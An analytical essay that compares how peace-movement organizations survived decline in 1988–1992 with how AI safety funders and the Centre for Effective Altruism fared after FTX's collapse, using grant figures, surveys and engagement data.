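In *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995), Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo, who both worked on the 1992 survey, used the 1988 answers to look for what distinguished the groups that later closed. According to Colwell and Bond's summary, across all the groups, closure was associated with small size, "adolescence" and a lack of legitimacy.

New groups lack contacts, trust and practice, but they begin with money and enthusiasm that can carry them through the first few years. The danger is greatest in adolescence, when these run out. Two-thirds of the smaller groups and almost half of the larger ones had started between 1980 and 1987, when the freeze campaign was drawing people in. Many of them would have used up their early enthusiasm at about the same time, with few new recruits to renew it.

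Even very old organizations can close. *Paradise Lost* (2009), a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, found strong evidence that communes became less likely to close as they matured, then more likely to close as they grew old. Yet Colwell and Bond name four organizations that had formed the core of the peace movement since the First World War: the American Friends Service Committee, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the War Resisters League and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. They expected older organizations like these to maintain an infrastructure for the next surge of peace activism, but they did not test this, and their data end in 1992.

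Edwards and Marullo also found that the causes of closure depended on the type of group. Small local groups closed when they lacked a minimum of structure and resources. A group without a budget, a board or a division of labor depends on a few people's free time, and it may not outlast their departure. Kim (2012) reports in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* that Edwards and Marullo had expected professional staff to help, but found that moderately professionalized small groups were more likely to die than those run entirely by volunteers. A plausible reason is that a part-time salary is a fixed cost that a group with a few thousand dollars a year can easily fail to meet, while volunteers can keep working through a year when little money comes in.

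For larger local groups, legitimacy and the group's own choices mattered more. Kim reports two of the relevant findings but does not say which kind of group they apply to. Groups that lobbied state or local government were less likely to close, and groups that took part in party elections were more likely to. Regular contact with officials probably gives a group some standing even when public enthusiasm fades, whereas supporting a candidate ties it to one side and that side's defeats.

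National groups did better if they had a broad focus on peace and avoided public affiliations that damaged their legitimacy. The finding about affiliations is relevant to effective altruism, whose best-known donor was convicted of fraud. The finding about breadth is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account of the National Woman's Party, which lasted for decades with a single aim. The difference may be that the Equal Rights Amendment was still unratified in 1960, so the party's members still had something to work for. A group organized around a treaty with the Soviet Union had much less to do after that country dissolved. If this is right, a group can safely keep a narrow aim only while that aim is both unachieved and relevant.

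The peace surveys add to Taylor's work mainly by comparing groups that lasted with groups that closed. Edwards and Marullo measured different traits from hers, so they did not test her five features directly, and neither loyalty nor a shared culture appears among their main findings. They do show that survival depended a good deal on ordinary matters such as size and money, which do not require special commitment.

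For the size of such effects, Kim's own study is more informative. Kim, whose thesis Edwards supervised, followed 177 environmental groups in North Carolina for seven years, during which 35 closed. With other traits held constant:

- Doubling a group's membership cut its odds of closing by about a quarter.
- Each extra point on a ten-point scale of involvement in lawsuits raised the odds by about 31%. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a small group can exhaust itself on one.
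- Formal affiliation with a larger organization multiplied the odds by 2.7, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

Groups run entirely by volunteers closed twice as often as groups with paid staff (28% against 14%), but this difference disappeared when Kim controlled for the other traits. All of these estimates are rough, because the model had a dozen predictors and only 35 closures. North Carolina's environmental groups had also not been through anything like the end of the Cold War.

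The result on affiliation still deserves attention because abeyance theory would suggest that ties to a surviving network help a group. Kim describes how such ties can hurt. A local group that relies on a parent organization for resources can lose them suddenly, or the parent can interfere in its work. Local chapters of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, for example, were more likely to disband if the central office had a strong influence on them. But Kim also cites some evidence that poor people's organizations lasted longer if they belonged to an organizing network. Whether a tie helps may depend on how many other resources the group has. Like a chapter that depends on its head office, a charity that depends on one donor can lose its funding suddenly, as some grantees of the FTX Future Fund did.

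### What the survivors gave up

The groups that lasted until 1992 had different priorities from the groups of 1988. In 1988, 16% of the larger groups and 22% of the smaller ones listed eliminating nuclear weapons worldwide among their three most important goals. In 1992, the figures were 9% and 7%. Among the larger groups, 49% still called it a major goal, slightly more than in 1988, but they had put other goals ahead of it. The share of larger groups with social justice as a major goal rose from 55% to 71%, and the share with environmental protection as a major goal rose from 21% to 40%.

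These figures reflect both groups that changed their aims and groups with outdated aims that closed and dropped out of the percentages. Closures alone could explain the rise for social justice. But the number of larger groups that called the environment a major goal rose from about 55 in 1988 to about 73 in 1992, even though far fewer groups were left to answer, so at least some surviving groups almost certainly adopted that goal.

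*Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (Marullo, 1996) used the same two surveys to study "frames", or how groups explain what is wrong and how to fix it. In 1988 many groups still framed peace as a matter between two superpowers, as the freeze campaign had. By 1992 they talked more about global interdependence and cooperation among many countries. Their frames had also become broader, more radical and less exclusive. Marullo calls these "retention frames" and connects them with abeyance because they help an organization hold together between surges.

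A retention frame works by giving committed activists what they want. People who have spent ten years in a movement will follow a complicated argument about the causes of war, and anything simpler may bore them. But Meyer observes that movements grow around simple demands that would fit on a placard, such as "freeze", so a message designed to keep old members may put off new ones. Colwell and Bond report that Marullo and his co-authors regarded retention framing as one way a movement's decline reinforces itself.

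The groups' activities also turned inward. Among the larger groups, the share that gave lectures or showed films fell from 90% to 70%, and the share that cultivated good relations with the press fell from 89% to 61%. Participation in civil disobedience fell from 27% to 17%. Draft counseling, which mostly serves people who already have doubts about fighting, became more common, rising from 19% to 33% among the smaller groups, though the Gulf War of 1991 may account for that. Groups also agreed more strongly than before that they opposed all wars, and less strongly that they were trying to influence American foreign policy. If convinced pacifists were the most likely to carry on, closures again explain some of this change.

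### Did the movement miss its chances?

Sawyers and Meyer, whose question about American feminism Kaftan took up, argued in *Missed Opportunities* (1999) that a movement in abeyance can overlook chances to change policy because it has turned inward to survive. They wrote about feminism in the 1980s, but the peace surveys also cover two periods that may have offered such chances, the months before the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War.

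The United States sent troops to the Persian Gulf in August 1990, five months before the war began. Colwell and Bond conclude that the peace movement was not mobilized enough in August for most groups even to oppose the deployment formally, but their figures suggest that more than half of the larger groups did. They asked groups to rate the statement that they had formally opposed it from 0 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The larger groups averaged 3.8, and the answers were so widely spread that most must have been close to either 0 or 6. Since the average was above the midpoint, more of them were probably near 6 than near 0.

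Few people turned out, however. About a third of the groups had members at the national demonstration in Washington, with a median attendance of 25 among the larger of these groups and 10 among the smaller. On 12 January 1991 the Senate authorized the war by 52 votes to 47, so three senators could have defeated the resolution by changing sides. The opportunity was real but limited, since President George H. W. Bush maintained that he did not need Congress's permission. The peace groups had seen the opportunity but lacked the numbers to make much of it, which is a different failure from the one Sawyers and Meyer describe.

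Their argument seems to fit nuclear weapons better, because groups gave nuclear aims lower priority just as the collapse of the Soviet Union made large cuts possible. But in the autumn of 1992 Congress voted to suspend American nuclear tests, one of the movement's oldest demands. This was also a real opening, and a good part of the movement was still working on it. That year 38% of the larger groups had a major goal of stopping the development, testing or deployment of particular weapons, almost exactly the same share as in 1988. How much these groups contributed to the vote is uncertain, since the share of larger groups that visited members of Congress had fallen from 70% to 52%.

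## The funders that kept paying for AI safety after FTX

Small peace groups closed when they lacked a minimum of money and structure, and many AI safety groups were at risk of closing for the same reason after FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund had put roughly $32 million into AI safety between February and August of that year. The funders that supported the field after the collapse are obvious candidates for its core.

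Five funders were active before FTX collapsed and kept paying for AI safety work afterward. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to individuals and new projects. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. Most of the table's figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that the crowdfunding platform Manifund keeps up to date for people seeking or giving grants.

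| Funder ($ millions; "est." marks an estimate) | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 290 in total for 2015–22 (est.) | 46 (est.) | 46, technical research only | 409 (technical research: 157) | 1,000, all catastrophic risks |
| SFF, all causes | 43 in total for 2019–22 (est.) | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| LTFF, all causes | 5–6 a year | 6.7 | 5–6 | 1.2 | 4, successor fund (est.) |
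| Longview | See 2024 | See 2024 | Under 29 in total for 2018–24 (est.) | 60 | 200 (est.) |
| Macroscopic | Not known | Not known | Not known | 30 | Up to 100, all causes |

For the years before 2023, multi-year totals are more useful than annual ones because Open Philanthropy often recorded a long grant all at once. In 2021, for example, it recorded $11 million for five years of work at one Berkeley research center.

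Several rows include money for other causes. AI received about $30 million of SFF's $33 million in 2023 and about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants that year. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, including engineered pandemics, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare. In the first row, the 2023 figure counts research on risks from advanced AI, while the 2025 figure counts every published grant from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, so part of the apparent ninefold rise comes from the change in definition. Spending on technical research is a fairer comparison, and it still more than tripled. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025.

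Some dollars may also appear in two rows, because Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and gave it $3.1 million in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is funding $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, nearly as much as Tallinn's $34 million. That makes SFF and Coefficient Giving less independent than they look, even if nobody has counted his money twice.

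None of the older funders with available figures cut its giving sharply in 2023. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, up from an average of about $36 million a year since 2015. SFF gave $33 million, up from an average of about $11 million a year since 2019, so Tallinn may have replaced a good part of what FTX had been giving. Money was tighter for small grants, and by August 2023 the LTFF was unusually short of funds. AI safety therefore lost its newest large donor but kept its older ones, a milder shock than the National Woman's Party or the peace groups went through.

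### A pause and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its capital had fallen during 2022, partly because Meta's shares had dropped. Longterm Wiki's automated summary of a later annual review puts the decline at 50%, followed by a recovery. Soon after the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, who led the longtermist grantmaking, announced that Open Philanthropy would honor its existing commitments but pause most new ones in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruist community growth. It would still make some urgent grants, especially small ones.

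The pause ended around the new year. Karnofsky (2023) describes in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how the staff decided what to fund next. They ranked nearly all of their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-backed funders had made. They placed one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant into parts, since the first million dollars may do much more good than the next.

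They also worked out how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% real return, spending 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% in about 50, so the time horizon made less difference than one might expect. They then divided the ranked grants into tiers and chose a cutoff that fitted the budget, with what Karnofsky calls "a heavy dose of intuition".

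About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending in those 18 months would have passed the new bar outright, and about 70% under some conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% still qualified. But he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funder. Former FTX grantees were now competing with Open Philanthropy's own, so a group could lose its grant in 2023 even though the total had not fallen.

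The higher bar narrowed the field, much as Taylor's theory would predict, but a few grantmakers did the narrowing, using a private ranking. Some readers asked them to publish it. One reader, who worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said that founders hesitate to begin a project if they cannot tell what the main funder wants.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* also invited applications from FTX grantees who had never received their money, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short and asked for existing material instead of a new proposal. But applicants had to meet the same rising standard as anyone else, and Open Philanthropy warned that a sizeable fraction might fail. It would give some weight to stability, but it did not plan to guarantee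 grantees against demands to return FTX money.

These terms are closer to a fast application route than to a bailout. It is unclear how much the program paid out. Five months later, a reader asked under the announcement how many grants it had made and apparently got no answer. Without a total, the histories of individual AI safety groups are the best evidence of how far Open Philanthropy's money replaced FTX's.

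Open Philanthropy kept growing. Alexander Berger, who later became its sole chief executive, reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, the most in any year until then. His *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) puts the figure at more than $750 million a year. These totals show that the institution was healthy, but they include grants for global health and farm animals, and AI safety's share of the growth was small until 2025.

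### What Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, decided to stop funding a handful of smaller areas. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) wrote that these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and apologized to the grantees for the surprise. Good Ventures was not leaving any field entirely and expected its total giving to keep rising. Even so, Berger wrote that relying so heavily on one funder "represents a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks.

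The announcement did not list the areas. A reader listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds, which is research on whether AI systems could matter morally. Some AI safety work also lost support. Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He said Lightcone could no longer get grants through Open Philanthropy, even though it worked on AI safety.

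Moskovitz answered critics at length in the comments. He wrote that he was worried about retribution for the couple's political work, and that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money. He thought AI safety deserved more of these limited resources, so he was cutting back partly to concentrate on it. That probably made mainstream AI safety work more secure and less conventional safety work less secure.

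Moskovitz also wanted some distance from the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, because he did not want to answer for everything its members did. He also wrote that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgment. Habryka called the new policy a blacklist of a whole community. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He accepted that other people might be avoiding some work because they feared his disapproval, and said he had not intended that.

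Habryka's second complaint covered the years both before and after FTX failed. He had helped build SFF and a smaller program, Lightspeed Grants, partly to bring in more donors, and he said Open Philanthropy's staff had repeatedly discouraged him. Another reader was not convinced, since Tallinn was already willing to fund both programs. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for lost time. He wrote that when FTX appeared, it had felt as though the movement was finally getting a plurality of donors.

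Good Ventures reversed part of the decision in October 2025, when it became willing to consider grants on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy, and some research on the long-term future. In 2026 Moskovitz funded grants through the institutions of Habryka's community, from which he had withdrawn two years earlier. He joined Tallinn in funding SFF and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking system that Habryka had announced.

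Much therefore depended on whether two donors still felt comfortable with the people they were funding. They remained committed to AI safety but were less committed to the movement around it, and Moskovitz was open about this.

### Did giving fall after 2022?

In 2025 Jacco Rubens, a member of the EA Forum, added up grants from public databases and concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022. A reader calculated from his data that between 2022 and 2024 longtermist grants fell by 13%, animal welfare grants by 23% and global health grants by 9%. By these figures, the hostile period affected funding for every main cause.

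The evidence for a continuing fall was weak. Rubens estimated the 2025 total from part of the year's grants. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than he had counted. Funders also publish many grants months late, so the latest year in such a compilation usually looks low. Open Philanthropy's database may have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens had also left out Longview, Macroscopic and Founders Pledge, which helps company founders give to charity.

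When readers pointed him to more data, Rubens added it and withdrew the conclusion. But the new sources covered only the later years, so his revised chart doesn't prove that giving rose after 2022 either. Giving may still have fallen modestly between 2022 and 2024, but the amounts Coefficient Giving, Longview and SFF gave in 2025 rule out a long decline through that year, at least for AI safety.

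AI seems to have fared better than the other longtermist causes. Rubens split Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants by subject and found that funding for AI had grown over roughly five years, while funding for the rest had stayed about level. Another reader doubted that the rest had held level, because ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had made severe cuts, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had also shrunk.

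SFF's grants fit that reader's experience better. In 2025 about $29 million of its $34 million went to AI, about $2.6 million to biological risks, and around $160,000 to other catastrophic risks. Its earlier rounds had given more to subjects such as nuclear war. If other funders made the same choice, total longtermist funding could have stayed stable while work outside AI lost money.

This counts against a simple version of the abeyance explanation. If the core had only been preserving the movement's old aims, it would presumably have protected nuclear and food security work too. The donors moved toward AI as AI advanced, so their steady funding was at least partly a response to events outside the movement.

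### Old funders and new money in 2026

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* concluded from its list that giving would rise steeply that year, and that nearly all the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Little money had yet come from donors drawn to the field by AI's new prominence.

As of 1 November, Manifund's list of funders totalled about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The five older funders, including the LTFF's successor, account for about 65% of the increase. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 19%, but its $250 million figure is a guess, and the foundation had not published its AI grants.

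The largest funder on the list began funding AI safety in 2015. Leaving aside the OpenAI Foundation and the newer Astralis Foundation, the next three are SFF, Longview and Macroscopic, which all date from 2018 or 2019. These early dates are the best evidence in the funding data for a core. If public alarm or the AI industry had been the main source of philanthropic money, one would expect new names at the top.

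Longview is an older organization, but it has only recently directed large sums to AI safety. By the end of 2025 it had directed about $89 million to reducing AI risk, more than $60 million of it in 2025 alone. It directed less than $29 million over the previous seven years, so it could have done little to replace the Future Fund in the winter of 2022.

Old organizations also handle money from new donors. Longview directs gifts from donors it mostly does not name. Coefficient Giving got more than $200 million of the $1 billion it directed in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. Some of these donors may have become interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared. If so, the core gave newcomers an institution to join, which would fit Taylor's theory well. But a list of organizations is not enough to tell how often this happened.

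The theory also does not explain why Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety spending in 2025 and not in 2023. A committed core explains why experienced grantmakers were available to spend more, but Berger attributes the increase partly to progress in AI. Better models had made safety experiments more practical, so the field was now short of money and people more than of ideas.

The list changed between July and November in ways that weaken the July conclusion. Astralis, which pools money from well over a dozen donors, planned to give about $100 million in 2026, as much as Macroscopic. It had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. In September the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The newer donors were still much smaller than Coefficient Giving.

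Lightcone Commons is an ambiguous case. It is new and expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, but its named funders include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF. The same is partly true of BlueDot Impact, a training organization that made more than 1,200 small grants in 2026. In 2025, Coefficient Giving had given it $25.6 million to cover three years. Counting the two organizations as independent new funders would understate how much of the money still came from the old donors.

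The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the older funders, closed in August 2026, when far more money was available than in 2022. It had started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025. Its managers blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. Its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which had a full-time head and started with about $0.9 million from the old fund. In September, BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers. Small grants were still available, but no longer mainly from an institution of the effective altruism movement.

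The estimates for 2026 are uncertain. In July the bulletin estimated Longview at $350 million by doubling the apparent increase in the first half of the year. The November figure of $200 million comes from a target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is a plan, and in March Berger had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically. But its published grants for 2026, plus three large ones missing from its database, already came to about $527 million, though one of those three covers two years. The increase is real even if the total falls well short of the plan.

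The growth of Manifund's grants database, Trace, shows that public records still miss a lot of AI safety funding. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reports that the database covered $2.8 billion of this funding in August 2026. By November it covered $3.5 billion. Much of the increase must come from better records, since only a few months had passed. Manifund also warns that software assigned most of the cause labels and that totals for funders that do not report are guesses.

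The list excludes most government and company spending. The Alignment Project, a British government program, has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The established funders dominate AI safety philanthropy but account for a smaller share of total spending on the problem.

### If the two donors had left

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF spent about $80 million on AI safety. About $48 million of that, or 60%, came from Moskovitz and Tuna, including their share of the LTFF's grants. A broader count would add roughly $32 million that AI companies spent on their own safety teams and $11 million for university research, mostly from a US government program, which would lower the couple's share to about 40%. Both counts are rough, but if the couple had lost interest in the winter of 2022, more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety could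 have disappeared.

The couple's share for 2025 is harder to calculate because Coefficient Giving, which supplied 72% of the money on Manifund's list, now has other donors. If Good Ventures paid for about four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, the same fraction as for its giving overall, the couple's share was about 58%. If all the outside donors' money went to AI and catastrophic risks, which is unlikely, the couple's share was 37%. For 2026, Coefficient Giving's plan and Moskovitz's gifts to SFF and Lightcone Commons make up 56% of the expected total, but the couple's share would be lower because some of Coefficient Giving's money comes from other donors.

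These percentages show the money at risk, and the eventual loss would probably have been smaller. Tallinn gave more after FTX failed and might have done so again. His fortune was about $900 million, compared with more than $12 billion for Moskovitz, but he could have covered a $48 million gap for several years if he had wanted to. He would have had to more than double his giving at short notice, though, and SFF had no staff comparable to Open Philanthropy's to investigate hundreds of requests. Many groups could have closed before anyone organized replacement funding.

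Relying on one couple brought some stability. Good Ventures could plan over decades, so a bad year for Meta's shares led to a higher bar for grants but not a general retreat from funding. Open Philanthropy tried to give groups time to plan before it stopped funding them. FTX, which had also been a dominant donor for a few months, gave its grantees no such notice. Having a second very rich donor whose money came from somewhere else protected the field in 2022.

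The drawback was that two people's limits on what they would fund also constrained the field. For over a year, even strong proposals for work on digital minds and some conservative AI policy needed other backers. Some other funders did support work on digital minds. Macroscopic includes AI welfare in its program, and Longview has run a private fund for digital minds. But neither normally takes unsolicited proposals, so people who did not know such funders had fewer alternatives.

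Moskovitz also thought the movement had become less appealing to other donors, and that this was related to how many marginal projects he had ended up funding. Berger wrote that the 2024 decision had sped up Open Philanthropy's plans to work with more donors. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025. That makes the field less exposed to the loss of a single donor than it was in 2022, but any outside donor who joins through Coefficient Giving will depend on the same grantmakers to decide what is worth funding.

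## The Centre for Effective Altruism from 2022 to 2026

Grants could keep AI safety groups open, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was mainly responsible for keeping effective altruists in touch with one another and bringing in new ones. It kept the movement's name and ran many of the places where members met, much as the National Woman's Party had done for feminists. Its programs shrank for two years after FTX failed and then grew again. It is less clear how much CEA contributed to AI safety, partly because some of the work that mattered most to AI safety moved out of CEA during this period.

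### Public opinion and the people who dropped the name

Few Americans knew enough about effective altruism to be hostile to it. Rethink Priorities, which does much of the movement's survey research, surveyed 4,890 US adults in the summer of 2024 and about 5,600 in early 2025. In the second survey, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Rethink Priorities used people's own explanations of effective altruism to estimate real awareness at 1–2% by a lenient standard and under 1% by a strict one.

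Of those who did know the movement, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. The first survey, *Pulse 2024*, had found 51% positive and 38% negative among people who met the strict standard. Rethink Priorities does not count this apparent recovery as a reliable change. Each sample had only about fifty such people, about 1% of the total, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

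People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism about a point lower than people who had not. The scandal probably explains some of the gap, but people who remember FTX may also follow the news more closely and have read other criticism of the movement. Both surveys took place well over a year after the collapse, so they do not measure how far opinion fell in 2022. When the researchers described the movement's ideas to people who had never heard of it, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively, whereas the feminists Taylor studied faced a much more hostile public.

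The damage was easier to see among people who already knew the movement well, many of whom began calling themselves "EA-adjacent". In its progress report for 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) describes a job candidate who had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her résumé. She changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post by a CEA employee that made fun of the habit. CEA also struggled to hire communications staff, partly because the state of the brand made some candidates nervous. The team grew from one full-time person to three during 2025, short of CEA's goal of seven by December.

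A former CEA employee who managed its grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021 thinks reputation is only part of the explanation. Writing in 2026, they could think of no long-standing effective altruist among their acquaintances who belonged to a local group, and only a handful who were active on the forum. In their view, community building moves newcomers toward jobs and then has little to offer them. They also argue that FTX was more a problem of trust than of image. The movement's leaders had promoted Bankman-Fried, so people were partly right to trust them less, and better publicity would not fix that.

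Some of the distancing from effective altruism began before FTX collapsed. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, who worked on community-building grants at Open Philanthropy, advised people recruiting for work on catastrophic risks to talk more about the risks and less about effective altruism and longtermism. William MacAskill later wrote that this may have been good advice at the time, but that FTX and the surge of interest in AI had pushed people much too far in that direction. A researcher who avoided the effective altruism label in 2024 may therefore have wanted to avoid association with the scandal, or may have found that "AI safety" described the job better.

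Either way, this fits Taylor's theory poorly, because in that theory the abeyance structure preserves a shared identity along with the aims. Much of the AI safety field kept aims that effective altruism had helped to spread but stopped using its name.

### The inquiry and the break-up of Effective Ventures

When FTX failed, CEA was a project of Effective Ventures and had no legal existence of its own. Effective Ventures' British and American charities also housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The British charity reported FTX's bankruptcy as a serious incident to its regulator, the Charity Commission, which opened an inquiry on 19 December 2022. Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023) reports that the regulator saw no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees but was worried about the charity's assets. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation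 into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) explains that the regulator was also concerned about possible conflicts of interest, because two trustees had connections to the FTX Foundation.

The inquiry ended in May 2024. The Charity Commission was satisfied that the trustees had moved quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve any conflicts of interest. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted the Commission's finding that there was "no evidence" of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money. *Charity Inquiry* records that the British charity returned $4,246,503, which leaves about $22.5 million of the $26.8 million settlement for the American charity to return. The findings were good for the trustees, but the Commission examined whether they had met their legal duties. It did not examine whether the movement's leaders should have trusted Bankman-Fried, which was what many of their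 critics cared about.

Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that its projects would leave and become independent. Giving What We Can completed its exit on 31 August 2024, and 80,000 Hours (2025) followed the next year with two new British entities, each with its own board. CEA set out its own plan in January 2024 in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, but two years later it was still part of Effective Ventures. It had merged with EA Funds in July 2025, and the combined organization was the only project left, which led one reader to ask why it was bothering to leave. CEA was then aiming to leave in early to mid-2026, and it is unclear whether it met that date.

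Centralization, one of Taylor's five features, was at least partly a liability for Effective Ventures. FTX had funded some of the charities' projects, but all of the projects then faced the same inquiry, settlement and delays. Breaking up the charities made a future scandal at one project less likely to disrupt the others.

The break-up changed the legal structure more than the network of people. The first board members that 80,000 Hours announced included an official from the UK's AI Security Institute, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had once worked for 80,000 Hours, and CEA's own chief operating officer. Open Philanthropy also paid for part of CEA's separation. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000, and it gave the American charity another $990,000 for the same purpose. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, filed both grants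 under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, and so treated the upkeep of a general effective altruist organization as part of its work on those risks.

### Principles first, then growth

Zach Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024. According to an automated summary on Longterm Wiki, the hiring committee considered hundreds of candidates, and both Effective Ventures boards backed its choice, citing his leadership of the American charity. During the search, the board was open to changing CEA's direction. CEA's *Stewardship*, the strategy Robinson published in March 2025, lists the alternatives he rejected: closing CEA, splitting it up, renaming it, or turning it into an AI organization.

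He committed CEA instead to a "principles-first" approach, which he explained publicly in August 2024. CEA would promote a way of deciding how to do the most good, which people could apply to poverty, farm animals, pandemics or AI. This kept the movement broad while donors' interest was moving toward AI. CEA therefore never set out to preserve AI safety in particular, and if it did preserve it, that was a by-product of preserving the wider movement.

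Robinson spent most of 2024 fixing problems within CEA. Between 2021 and 2023, CEA's spending had risen from $6.9 million to $25.1 million while its staff grew only from 24 to 34, so it didn't have enough people to run its much bigger programs well. In 2024 it cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, mostly from events, and hired more than 20 people. It explicitly put off trying to grow the movement. CEA's own decisions may therefore have caused some of that year's fall in engagement, just as the National Woman's Party caused some of its own losses.

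The 2025–26 strategy reversed this. "Stewardship" meant that CEA would take more responsibility for the whole movement, though CEA stressed that it did not own the movement. The first aim was growth, and Robinson described this as the first concerted attempt at it since FTX. He also wanted to improve the brand, find more donors and strengthen CEA itself. He wrote that the movement had been in a "defensive crouch" for more than two years. A year later CEA said that "downward spirals" had threatened the movement's existence. Unlike Paul's circle, CEA's leaders held back for only about a year and then tried to expand.

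Robinson called growth "Community Building 101". The former employee disagrees, and thinks the idea comes from startups. CEA and 80,000 Hours had both gone through Y Combinator, a program for new companies, and the movement often describes recruitment as a funnel. When the former employee managed grants to local groups, CEA judged the groups largely by whether their members got potentially high-impact jobs. That gave organizers a reason to steer members toward particular careers when they were supposed to be helping them think through an open question. The former employee adds that if the real purpose is to fill jobs in AI safety, it would be more honest to recruit for AI safety directly.

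### Engagement since 2022

CEA sorts the people who use its programs into tiers. The first includes anyone who reads three or more pages of its main website or clicks a link in its newsletter, and it grew from about 47,000 people in 2024 to 58,000 in 2025. Regular participants grew from about 8,000 to 10,000, and people beginning to act on the movement's ideas from about 3,900 to 4,900. The last tier, people in apparently high-impact jobs who had recently used a CEA program, grew from about 2,250 to 2,700, although CEA lost access to some of the data in November.

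CEA reports these increases as 20–25%, after "moderate" falls in 2023 and 2024. Its counts support that range, but several of its percentages for individual programs do not match the counts beside them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change, as CEA gives it | Change, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at EA Global, the main conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% | +28% |
| People at EAGx, the regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +20% | +13% |
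| Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% | +1% |
| Forum users who read 20 or more posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | 0% | −1% |
| Newsletter readers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% | +18% |
| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% | +37% |
| Graduates of introductory courses, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | +209% | +108% |
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | +233% | +133% |
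| Highly engaged members, other supported university groups | about 200 | about 275 | +135% | +38% |
| CEA staff | 42 | 66 | +57% | +57% |

The three largest errors probably have the same cause. CEA seems to have given the new total as a percentage of the old one, so a rise from 36 members to 84 was reported as growth of 233% instead of 133%. The corrected figures still show strong growth at universities, but from a tiny base.

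The forum hardly grew, but this was still an improvement, because its use had been falling and CEA had cut the forum's team from about five full-time staff to two. The conferences did better and also produced some evidence of commitment. At EA Global and EAGx events in 2025, 151 people took Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10% of their income and another 205 took a trial pledge. Giving What We Can counts each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, and by that measure the total was 76% higher than in 2024.

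Part of the growth came from CEA offering more events. In 2025 it supported nine of its smaller EA Summits, up from three, and held its largest online event ever. The totals count real participants, but they measure CEA's programs more than the size of the movement.

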